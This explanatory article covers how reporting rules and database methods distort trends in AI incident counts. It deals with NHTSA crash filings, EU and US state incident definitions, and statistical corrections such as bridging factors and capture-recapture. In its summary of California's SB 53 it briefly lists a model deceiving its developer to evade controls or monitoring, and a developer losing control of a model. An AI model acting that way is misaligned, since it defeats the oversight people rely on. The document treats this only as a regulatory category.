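Waymo expects its figures for injuries and air bag deployments to be unaffected, which makes them a better basis for a trend. This expectation is clearly right for air bags, but the order seems to leave a small gap for injuries. The wording of the third amendment does not appear to require a report if a passenger has a sore neck after a low-damage rear-end collision and doesn't go to hospital.

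IIHS, an American road-safety institute, judges in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the new damage threshold is closer than the old one to the threshold for human drivers. Its example of a trivial crash that was reportable under the old rules is a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. As the third amendment is worded, that scrape would still be reportable if it caused any damage, because no other vehicle was involved.

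### Reports, crashes and what companies notice

The amendment reduced the number of reports even more than the number of reportable crashes. Under the 2023 rules, a company had to report a crash even if another company had already done so, and had to update its report on the most serious crashes on the tenth day. If two companies were responsible for a car whose passenger went to hospital, NHTSA received at least four reports. Since June 2025, one report has been enough, unless one of the companies has different information or learns something new. Counting rows in the files would therefore show a much steeper fall than counting crashes. NHTSA supplies an incident number for matching reports of the same crash, though it can be missing or wrong.

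NHTSA also changed how it sorts crashes for its charts. It used to sort them by whether the vehicle had an automated driving system and now sorts them by which system was on, according to its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A crash therefore moves from one chart to the other if the car had automated driving but was using only driver assistance.

All these changes are at least easy to find. NHTSA keeps separate data files for the periods before and after 16 June 2025, and its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) contains a dated log of every release. When the second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023, NHTSA ended one release on 14 May so that old and new reports would not mix.

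A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that a crash is recorded, because a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators have cameras and a data link on every car, but many makers of driver-assistance systems learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. When NHTSA announced the first data release, it warned that the figures cannot be used to compare manufacturers' safety, partly because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise concludes that the order is good for monitoring incidents but not, by itself, for comparing risk.

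Even so, these crash filings are far better evidence than a search of the news. A company that fails to report faces a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in the top tier of their evidence scale, which covers harm that an analyst can read directly from an authoritative source.

### The European and state definitions

The newer AI laws cover a much wider range of harm, but most have far higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

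- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's, but the OECD counts any injury, while the Act requires serious harm. The duty to report also covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants, and the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". Mengesha and colleagues complain that the definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

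California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with extremely large amounts of computing power, to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
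- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That incident must also involve the model acting in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, so a count of incidents under SB 53 could mix harms with what the OECD would call hazards.

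New York's RAISE Act also uses the term "critical safety incident". Mengesha and colleagues say both state laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers.

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
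| EU, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The dates in the first row were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In practice, this will also delay incident reporting for these systems, because the duty to report applies only to systems that count as high-risk. The New York deadline and revenue threshold come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

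### One death under five rules

Suppose an ambulance service in Lyon uses software to rank emergency calls by urgency. A European company built the software on a frontier model from a large Californian developer. The software ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, the ambulance arrives an hour late, and the caller dies.

| Rule | If it happens in December 2026 | If it happens in January 2028 |
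|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No report, because the duty does not apply yet | Report within 10 days |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Probably a report, if the model's error led to the death | Same |
| California, SB 53 | No report | No report |
| New York, RAISE Act | No report, because the act is not in force | Almost certainly no report |
| NHTSA's order | No report, because no vehicle crashed | Same |

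Software that sets priorities for emergency calls is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so from December 2027 the European company would have to report the incident to the French authorities. The Californian developer would not have to report it to its home state, since nobody stole the model, lost control of it or was deceived by it. That would be true even if the same fault killed 60 people in one night, which is above the threshold of 50, because ranking calls badly is not one of the ways a model has to act for the risk to count as catastrophic.

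The AIID could accept the case in either year, as long as a journalist found out about it. One death could therefore appear in a public database but in no official count, or in two official files but in no public database.

### What the public will see

NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, with one row per report. Companies can ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Withholding them can make a crash hard to interpret, but doesn't remove it from the count.

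The other regimes will reveal much less. Under the EU Act, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets or share them with the public. They also find no requirement in either state law to disclose incident reports. However, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year from 2027.

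A confidential report can help a regulator investigate an incident, but outsiders can't use it to correct a public trend, because they can't check whether a 50% rise in the AIID matches any rise in the official files. California's summary would help a little, but it would give a yearly total without the individual cases, so outsiders couldn't recount it if the definition changed.

### What the crime record suggests will happen

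Only the crash order has been in force long enough to show a trend, so any claim about trends under the other laws is an inference from police statistics and from that order.

The first years' counts will probably reflect compliance more than harm. Some police forces in England and Wales were slow to adopt the 1998 counting rules even though they had been recording crime for generations, and companies reporting AI incidents will have no such experience. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa, and in mid-2026, five years after the order, it was still working with them to correct this. The EU's category for fundamental rights looks especially likely to produce uneven figures, because a company has to decide whether its own system led to a breach of the law, and a cautious legal department might report dozens of cases where another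 reports none.

If this is right, reports should rise in the second and third years even at companies whose products and customer numbers have barely changed. The prediction is wrong if those companies report about as many incidents in the first year as in the third.

Later amendments will probably create breaks in the data with known dates. NHTSA changed its order three times in four years, and the EU changed its timetable before the high-risk duty took effect. Whether a change will raise or lower the count is harder to predict. The FBI's new definition of rape raised the count of rapes, while NHTSA's latest amendment, which aimed to reduce the burden on companies, lowered the count of crashes. The crash series could also end, because the current order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

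One break in the count is scheduled for 2 August 2028, when the EU extends incident reporting to high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Reports on these systems will cover five months of 2028 and all of 2029, so the total is likely to rise in 2029 even if the systems become no more dangerous.

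## How to compare counts across a change of method

Anyone who compares the EU's incident reports for 2029 with those for 2027 will have the same problem that English crime statisticians had in 1998. The strongest solution is to count the same events under both sets of rules, but this needs the most cooperation from whoever runs the database. Outsiders can use most of the weaker methods, which rely more on assumptions.

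### Counting the same records twice

Health statisticians have the most practice at this. They sort deaths by cause using the International Classification of Diseases, and each revision moves some deaths from one cause to another. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the break by taking 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, and coding each one under both revisions. They then calculated a "comparability ratio" for each cause:

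C = deaths under the new revision ÷ deaths under the old revision

This ratio is called a bridging factor. For septicemia (blood poisoning) it was 21,258 ÷ 17,791, or 1.19, so a 19% rise in the count between 1998 and 1999 would reflect only the change of method.

The ratios vary widely by cause of death. *Comparability ratio*, a page from the US public health agency CDC, gives final values of 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia, 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease and 1.00 for homicide. Fewer deaths are attributed to pneumonia because the new rules more often treat it as a consequence of another illness, which then becomes the official cause.

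An AI incident database could do the same. In an invented example, editors are about to adopt new rules. They draw a random sample of 400 past submissions, each about a different event, and judge every one under both the old rules and the new:

| | New rules accept | New rules reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules accept | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Old rules reject | 35 | 265 | 300 |
| Total | 125 | 275 | 400 |

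The bridging factor is 125 ÷ 100 = 1.25. Its uncertainty comes from the 45 submissions on which the two sets of rules disagree. The standard error of the factor's logarithm is √(45 ÷ (100 × 125)) = 0.06, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.25 × e^(±1.96 × 0.06), or 1.11 to 1.41.

Suppose the database recorded 300 incidents in the last year of the old rules and 420 in the first year of the new ones, a raw rise of 40%. Multiplying the first figure by the conversion factor of 1.25 gives 375, so the like-for-like rise is 12%. Uncertainty in the factor alone puts that rise anywhere from zero to 26%. Adding the chance variation in the two yearly counts widens the range to between a 7% fall and a 35% rise, which still excludes 40%. The editors could narrow the range with a larger sample.

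The sample has to include submissions that the editors rejected. If they rechecked only the 100 they had accepted, they would find that 90 still passed and conclude that the new rules lower the count by a tenth, when the rules actually raise it by a quarter. The equivalent for AIM would be to run the old and new classifiers on the same month of news, about 30,000 candidate events.

It's also easy to make the confidence interval too narrow. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* uses the septicemia ratio to estimate how many deaths the state should have expected in 1999 if only the classification had changed. The interval is 375.3 to 382.7, and the actual number was 376. But that interval is only about 1% either side of its midpoint, apparently because it covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. Chance alone can move a count of 376 by 10%, yet under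 the Wisconsin method, 390 deaths would have looked like a real increase. The test that Anderson and colleagues recommend also allows for chance variation in the number of deaths.

Bridging factors go out of date when the mix of cases changes. The ratio for kidney failure was 1.29 for deaths in 1996. By 1999, doctors were reporting about 1,900 more deaths from end-stage renal disease, which only the new revision counts as kidney failure. Anderson and colleagues thought the true ratio had risen to about 1.4. AI incidents change much faster than causes of death. If a new rule doubles the number of deepfake records and doesn't affect the others, the factor is 1.2 when deepfakes are a fifth of the old count and 1.5 when they are half.

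For the same reason, CDC warns against applying a national ratio to one age group or sex. Separate factors for each type of incident would help, but each factor needs enough cases. Anderson and colleagues generally left out any ratio based on fewer than 20 deaths, and many types of AI incident have fewer records than that in a year.

### Reclassifying the old records

If nobody counted incidents with both methods at the time of the change, the next best option is to apply one fixed method to every past record. The OECD has tried this by re-annotating older AIM entries. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* did it for the AIID, using one language-model tool to sort all 1,200 incidents that were in the database in October 2025 by type and cause of risk. Recoding the archive by hand is also feasible. Paeth and colleagues reviewed two independent classification schemes that annotators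 had applied to the same 750 or so incidents.

A fixed method also has to classify incidents well. Mengesha and colleagues compared their language model with three or four human raters in judging whether incidents matched a given question. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, the model's average agreement with the humans was 0.69, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.56. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. These results are encouraging, but the researchers ran only one model, once, so we don't know whether a second run would sort the incidents the same way.

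The more serious problem is that only the records the database kept can be reclassified, so reclassification can make a trend less accurate. Suppose 1,000 genuine incidents reach the news every year. The old classifier catches 600 of them and lets in 200 irrelevant stories, for 800 records. The new classifier catches 900 and lets in no irrelevant stories, so the raw count rises by about 13%. Running the new classifier on the old records removes the 200 irrelevant stories but can't recover the 400 incidents the old classifier missed. That leaves at most 600 old records to compare with 900 new ones, an apparent rise of at least 50%, although the number of incidents in the news hasn't changed.

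Now the database's staff run the new classifier on the 800 old records. It removes the 200 irrelevant ones but also wrongly rejects one in ten of the 600 genuine ones, leaving 540. The cleaned series rises from 540 to 900, or 67%, although the number of genuine incidents has not changed. The labels are now consistent, but the earlier count still lacks the 400 genuine incidents that the old classifier rejected.

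Running the new classifier on all the old candidate events would fix this example, but the OECD's re-annotation seems to cover only records already in AIM. Even the full set of candidates leaves out events that the news service never tagged as AI-related or that no newspaper reported.

### Keeping dated copies

A database that changes every day can't show what it contained last year unless somebody saved a copy. With two dated copies, an analyst can break down the difference between them. Suppose a database held 1,400 incidents on 1 January 2026 and 1,800 a year later. The net increase of 400 might consist of 330 incidents that happened in 2026, plus 90 older ones that editors found during the year, minus 20 that they removed or merged. Only the 330 are evidence of how many incidents happened in 2026.

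Undated figures are hard to reconcile. Mengesha and colleagues worked from a copy of the AIID with 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports. In May 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gave the total in its title. Readers can't tell whether the 614 extra reports in Mengesha and colleagues' copy were added between the two dates or come from a different way of counting.

Dated copies also show how late records tend to arrive, so they can be used to estimate how many are still to come. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report for autonomous vehicles, and a median delay of one day for deepfakes since 2021. The curve fitted to the vehicle delays implies that about 74% of reports appear within 90 days. If a database has 14 vehicle incidents from a month that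 ended 90 days ago, the best estimate of the final number is 14 ÷ 0.74, or about 19.

Correcting counts for reporting delays works only if future delays resemble past ones. If an editor spends months searching old newspapers and adds many incidents from years ago, a correction based on earlier delays will be too small. Saved copies of the database also can't correct for a change in the recording rules, but they preserve evidence for doing so later. They cost almost nothing, so every database should publish them.

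### Estimating what both databases missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same idea works with two lists of incidents:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where

- N is the estimated number of events, including those on neither list;
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events on each list;
- m is the number of events on both.

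Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 are in both. The second database contains 30 of the first one's 200, or 15%. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The two databases together hold 320 different incidents, so they would be missing 680.

The reasoning fails if an incident on one list is more likely than average to be on the other. This is a serious problem for AI incident databases, since Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM draw on substantially the same sources. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents but the press covers only 400. The first database records half of the covered incidents (200) and the second records 37.5% of them (150). They will have about 75 in common, and the formula gives 200 × 150 ÷ 75 = 400, which is the number of incidents the press covered.

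So the formula has estimated the number of incidents the press covered, and it leaves out the other 600. If the press covers 600 of 1,000 incidents the next year, the estimate will rise by half with no increase in harm. In practice, the estimate would probably be lower than the number of covered incidents, because both databases are likely to pick up the most famous ones.

Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the analyst fails to recognise 15 of the 75 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 400 to 500. Such failures are likely because databases describe the same event differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that the AIID and AIAAIC use different data fields. AIAAIC also lists controversies that the AIID would never accept, and these add to n but cannot add to m.

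Researchers can use more lists and model the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) did this with the sources that report deaths at sea. It estimated that the records cover 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and 62% to 81% of deaths, as one would expect if large disasters are harder to miss. The model accounts for some causes of shared reporting, such as the severity of an incident, but some dependence may remain, according to the study. The records may also name only the first source or two for each incident, which would make the overlap between sources look too small.

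For AI, the best second list would come from somewhere other than the news. One possible source is companies' filings with the US financial regulator. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with such filings but could match them only by type of risk, so a match meant that the company had disclosed that kind of risk, not that it had described the incident. The sample includes no private companies, though OpenAI alone has more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet. Court records or insurance claims might work better for harms that lead to a claim.

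### Testing how much error a conclusion can survive

When researchers can't measure the error, they can still work out how large it would have to be to overturn a result. Pina-Sánchez, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of measurement error in police recorded crime rates*, wrote software that does this for police data. They treat the recorded crime rate as the true rate multiplied by a recording rate between 0 and 1, which can vary with whatever the analyst is studying. The analyst picks plausible ranges for the recording rate and for how strongly it varies, divides the recorded crime rates by the implied recording rates, and reruns the original analysis for every combination.

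Pina-Sánchez and colleagues use the example of criminal damage in 982 London neighbourhoods. Police recorded 0.26 fewer offences per 1,000 residents, against an average of 2.71, where neighbours' trust in one another and readiness to step in was one standard deviation higher. The researchers tried recording rates from 25% to 45%, and also let the rate rise or fall by up to 10% for each standard deviation of trust. The benefit of trust remained, and in most scenarios it was larger than the original analysis had estimated. If police record a quarter of offences everywhere, it was about four times as large.

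Dividing every figure by 0.25 accounts for the factor of four, and the gap between neighbourhoods is still about 10%. The result is more sensitive to the second assumption. If residents who trust one another also report more of the damage they see, the police figures understate the benefit.

Similarly, a trend can be misleading if the recording rate changes over time. The rate for criminal damage in England and Wales rose from roughly 25% in 2011/12 to 45% in 2018/19, which would raise recorded offences by 80% even if the actual number of offences stayed the same.

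We can apply the same kind of test to the AIID's rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Suppose an analyst thinks that the inclusion probability rose by between 0% and 40%, and the number of records per event by between 0% and 10%. Harm then grew by between 1% and 55%. These ranges only just support the claim that harm increased, and the claim that it increased by half holds only if the inclusion probability and the number of records per event barely changed.

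Choosing the ranges is the weak point. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues could base theirs on a victimisation survey, but ranges for AI incidents would be mostly guesswork. Their model also assumes that police never record too many crimes, so anyone applying it to AIM would have to add a term for duplicates and irrelevant stories.

A related method corrects for records filed in the wrong category. *A Unified Bayesian Framework for Modeling Measurement Error in Multinomial Data* (2023) applies it to crimes that Colorado police reported in 2022, where half of the counts by category were zero. A zero can mean that no such crime occurred or that the police filed it under another category, and the method allows for both. It assumes that police are equally likely to mistake any crime for any other, which the paper describes as somewhat unrealistic. The MIT tracker's labels would need a similar correction,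 based on how often its model mislabels incidents from each category as each of the others.

### Asking a narrower question

"Are AI incidents increasing?" may have no useful answer, because it combines car crashes with fake celebrity adverts. Mengesha and colleagues propose asking about one harm at a time, in a form they call SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk;
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm;
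- **Risk event:** the harm to count;
- **Timeframe:** the period.

An analyst might ask, for example, how many crashes with injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads in a year. The analyst then estimates both harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash filings |
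| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains |

The method requires abstaining if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. Otherwise, the result gets the confidence level of the weaker of the two estimates. The harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use both rise, and "receding" if both fall. It is "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use falls, which was the result for chatbots and self-harm, and "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per use rises. If the data can't establish both directions, the harm is "unclassifiable".

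Three of the other four questions that Mengesha and colleagues tried turned out to be unclassifiable:

| Question | Evidence on harm | Evidence on exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of autonomous vehicles | 537 in 2024, 1,021 in 2025 | About 57 million miles, then 187 million | Mitigating |
| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | Breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the sector | Number of attacks unknown | Unclassifiable |
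| Wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors | A handful of documented cases a year | Share of police forces using it, extrapolated from 2020 | Unclassifiable |
| People who lose money to deepfake investment scams | Complaints about all investment fraud rose from 48,000 to 73,000 | Number of attempts unknown | Unclassifiable |

The figures on breaches and investment scams could each be misread as showing a dramatic trend. The breach figures come from Verizon, a telecoms company whose set of contributors changes every year, and most breaches in the sector involved firms of unknown size. The FBI's annual report on internet crime had a section on AI for the first time in 2025. It linked about 4,400 investment complaints to AI, but there is no comparable number for 2024.

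Mengesha and colleagues' software for searching incident databases also gives no answer if either period has fewer than three full matches. By that rule, the AIID's two chatbot cases for 2024 are too few to support a trend.

### Whether stable biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is safer than estimating either one, because stable biases cancel. If b is the ratio of the recorded figure to the true one, then

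recorded growth = true growth × (b₂ ÷ b₁)

A source that captures 5% of harm in both years gives the right growth rate, provided the measurement protocol stays fixed. If the protocol changes, the ratio of the shares captured in the two years, b₂ ÷ b₁, is no longer 1, and the growth rate is wrong by exactly that factor. This ratio is the bridging factor, which has to be measured to correct the growth rate.

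Their own vehicle example does not meet this condition, because NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules on 16 June 2025, nearly halfway through the second period. On the published figures, crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, or 42%. An NHTSA presentation lists 434 crashes for the first half of 2025, which leaves about 590 for the second half. If the narrower rules had cut the second half's count by 21%, as in the earlier illustration, the old rules would have produced about 1,180 crashes for the year, and the rate would have fallen by 33% rather than 42%.

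The mileage is uncertain too. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. If the higher share is right, the industry drove only about 137 million miles in 2025. With the corrected crash count, that gives 8.6 crashes per million miles, a fall of just 9%. The label "mitigating" still fits because the rate falls even after both adjustments, but the improvement is smaller than first estimated.

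Their simulation put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%, but it doesn't account for the rule change. They assumed that each year's crash count is probably within about 10% of the truth, while the correction for 2025 is about 15%. They also spread the errors evenly around the published figures, although a rule change pushes one year's figure in a known direction. An analyst who knows of such a change should correct the estimate before simulating.

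### The public-health approach

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to place each type of harm in one of six phases, from no evidence that it occurs, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. The method corrects incident counts for late reports, divides them by a measure of exposure, and adjusts for media attention.

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, so the researchers could check the AIID's vehicle incidents against a mandatory record. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). When the researchers used each source separately to assign a phase to each month, the two phases matched 15% of the time, against about 10% expected by chance.

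The test is somewhat unfair to the AIID. Its series seems to include Tesla incidents and incidents outside California, which the researchers filter out later. It also has no more than four incidents a month, so much of the monthly variation is noise. Still, the mandatory record showed shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that did not appear in the AIID at all, so statistical adjustment can't replace data that nobody collected.

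There is no mandatory record of deepfakes to check against. The researchers measured exposure by how many GitHub users had starred eight deepfake tools, and media attention by Google searches for "deepfake". After they adjusted for both, risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count began to rise sharply. The result held when they varied the model's settings, but stars measure developers' interest in a tool, not how many fakes people make with it.

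The researchers conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. They illustrate this with the AIID's vehicle reports, picking out the arrival of Waymo and the arrival and departure of Cruise, another robotaxi company, as turning points. Their reading is sensible, but they already knew the history. A proper test would give the reports to experts who hadn't seen the California data and compare their answers with that data.

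McGregor, who worked on both frameworks, presented them in May 2026 at a workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards agency. He said nowcasting is possible "but also super hard". He advised people to be specific about incident types and to separate accidents, security incidents and deliberate misuse. Separating them would also help with breaks in series, because a new rule for recording deepfakes would not change the count of accidents.

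### What a trend claim should state

Anyone who publishes a trend in AI incidents can make it checkable by stating a few facts:

- the counts for both periods, as well as the percentage change;
- what one record stands for, and which version of the definition applied;
- the date of the copy of the database, and whether the count uses the date of the event or the date of entry;
- how long each period had to collect late reports;
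- every known change in rules, software, sources or searching between the periods, with its date;
- the bridging factor for each change and its confidence interval, or a statement that nobody has measured one;
- the measure of exposure, and whether it is a count or an estimate;
- how much the inclusion probability would have to change to reverse the conclusion.

Companies reported 537 autonomous vehicle crashes with injury or property damage to NHTSA for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. From 16 June 2025 they no longer had to report some minor crashes, and nobody has measured the effect. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million miles in 2024 to between 137 and 234 million in 2025, so crashes per mile probably fell. Even at the lowest mileage estimate, the true 2025 count would have to be at least a quarter higher than the reported count for the rate not to have fallen.
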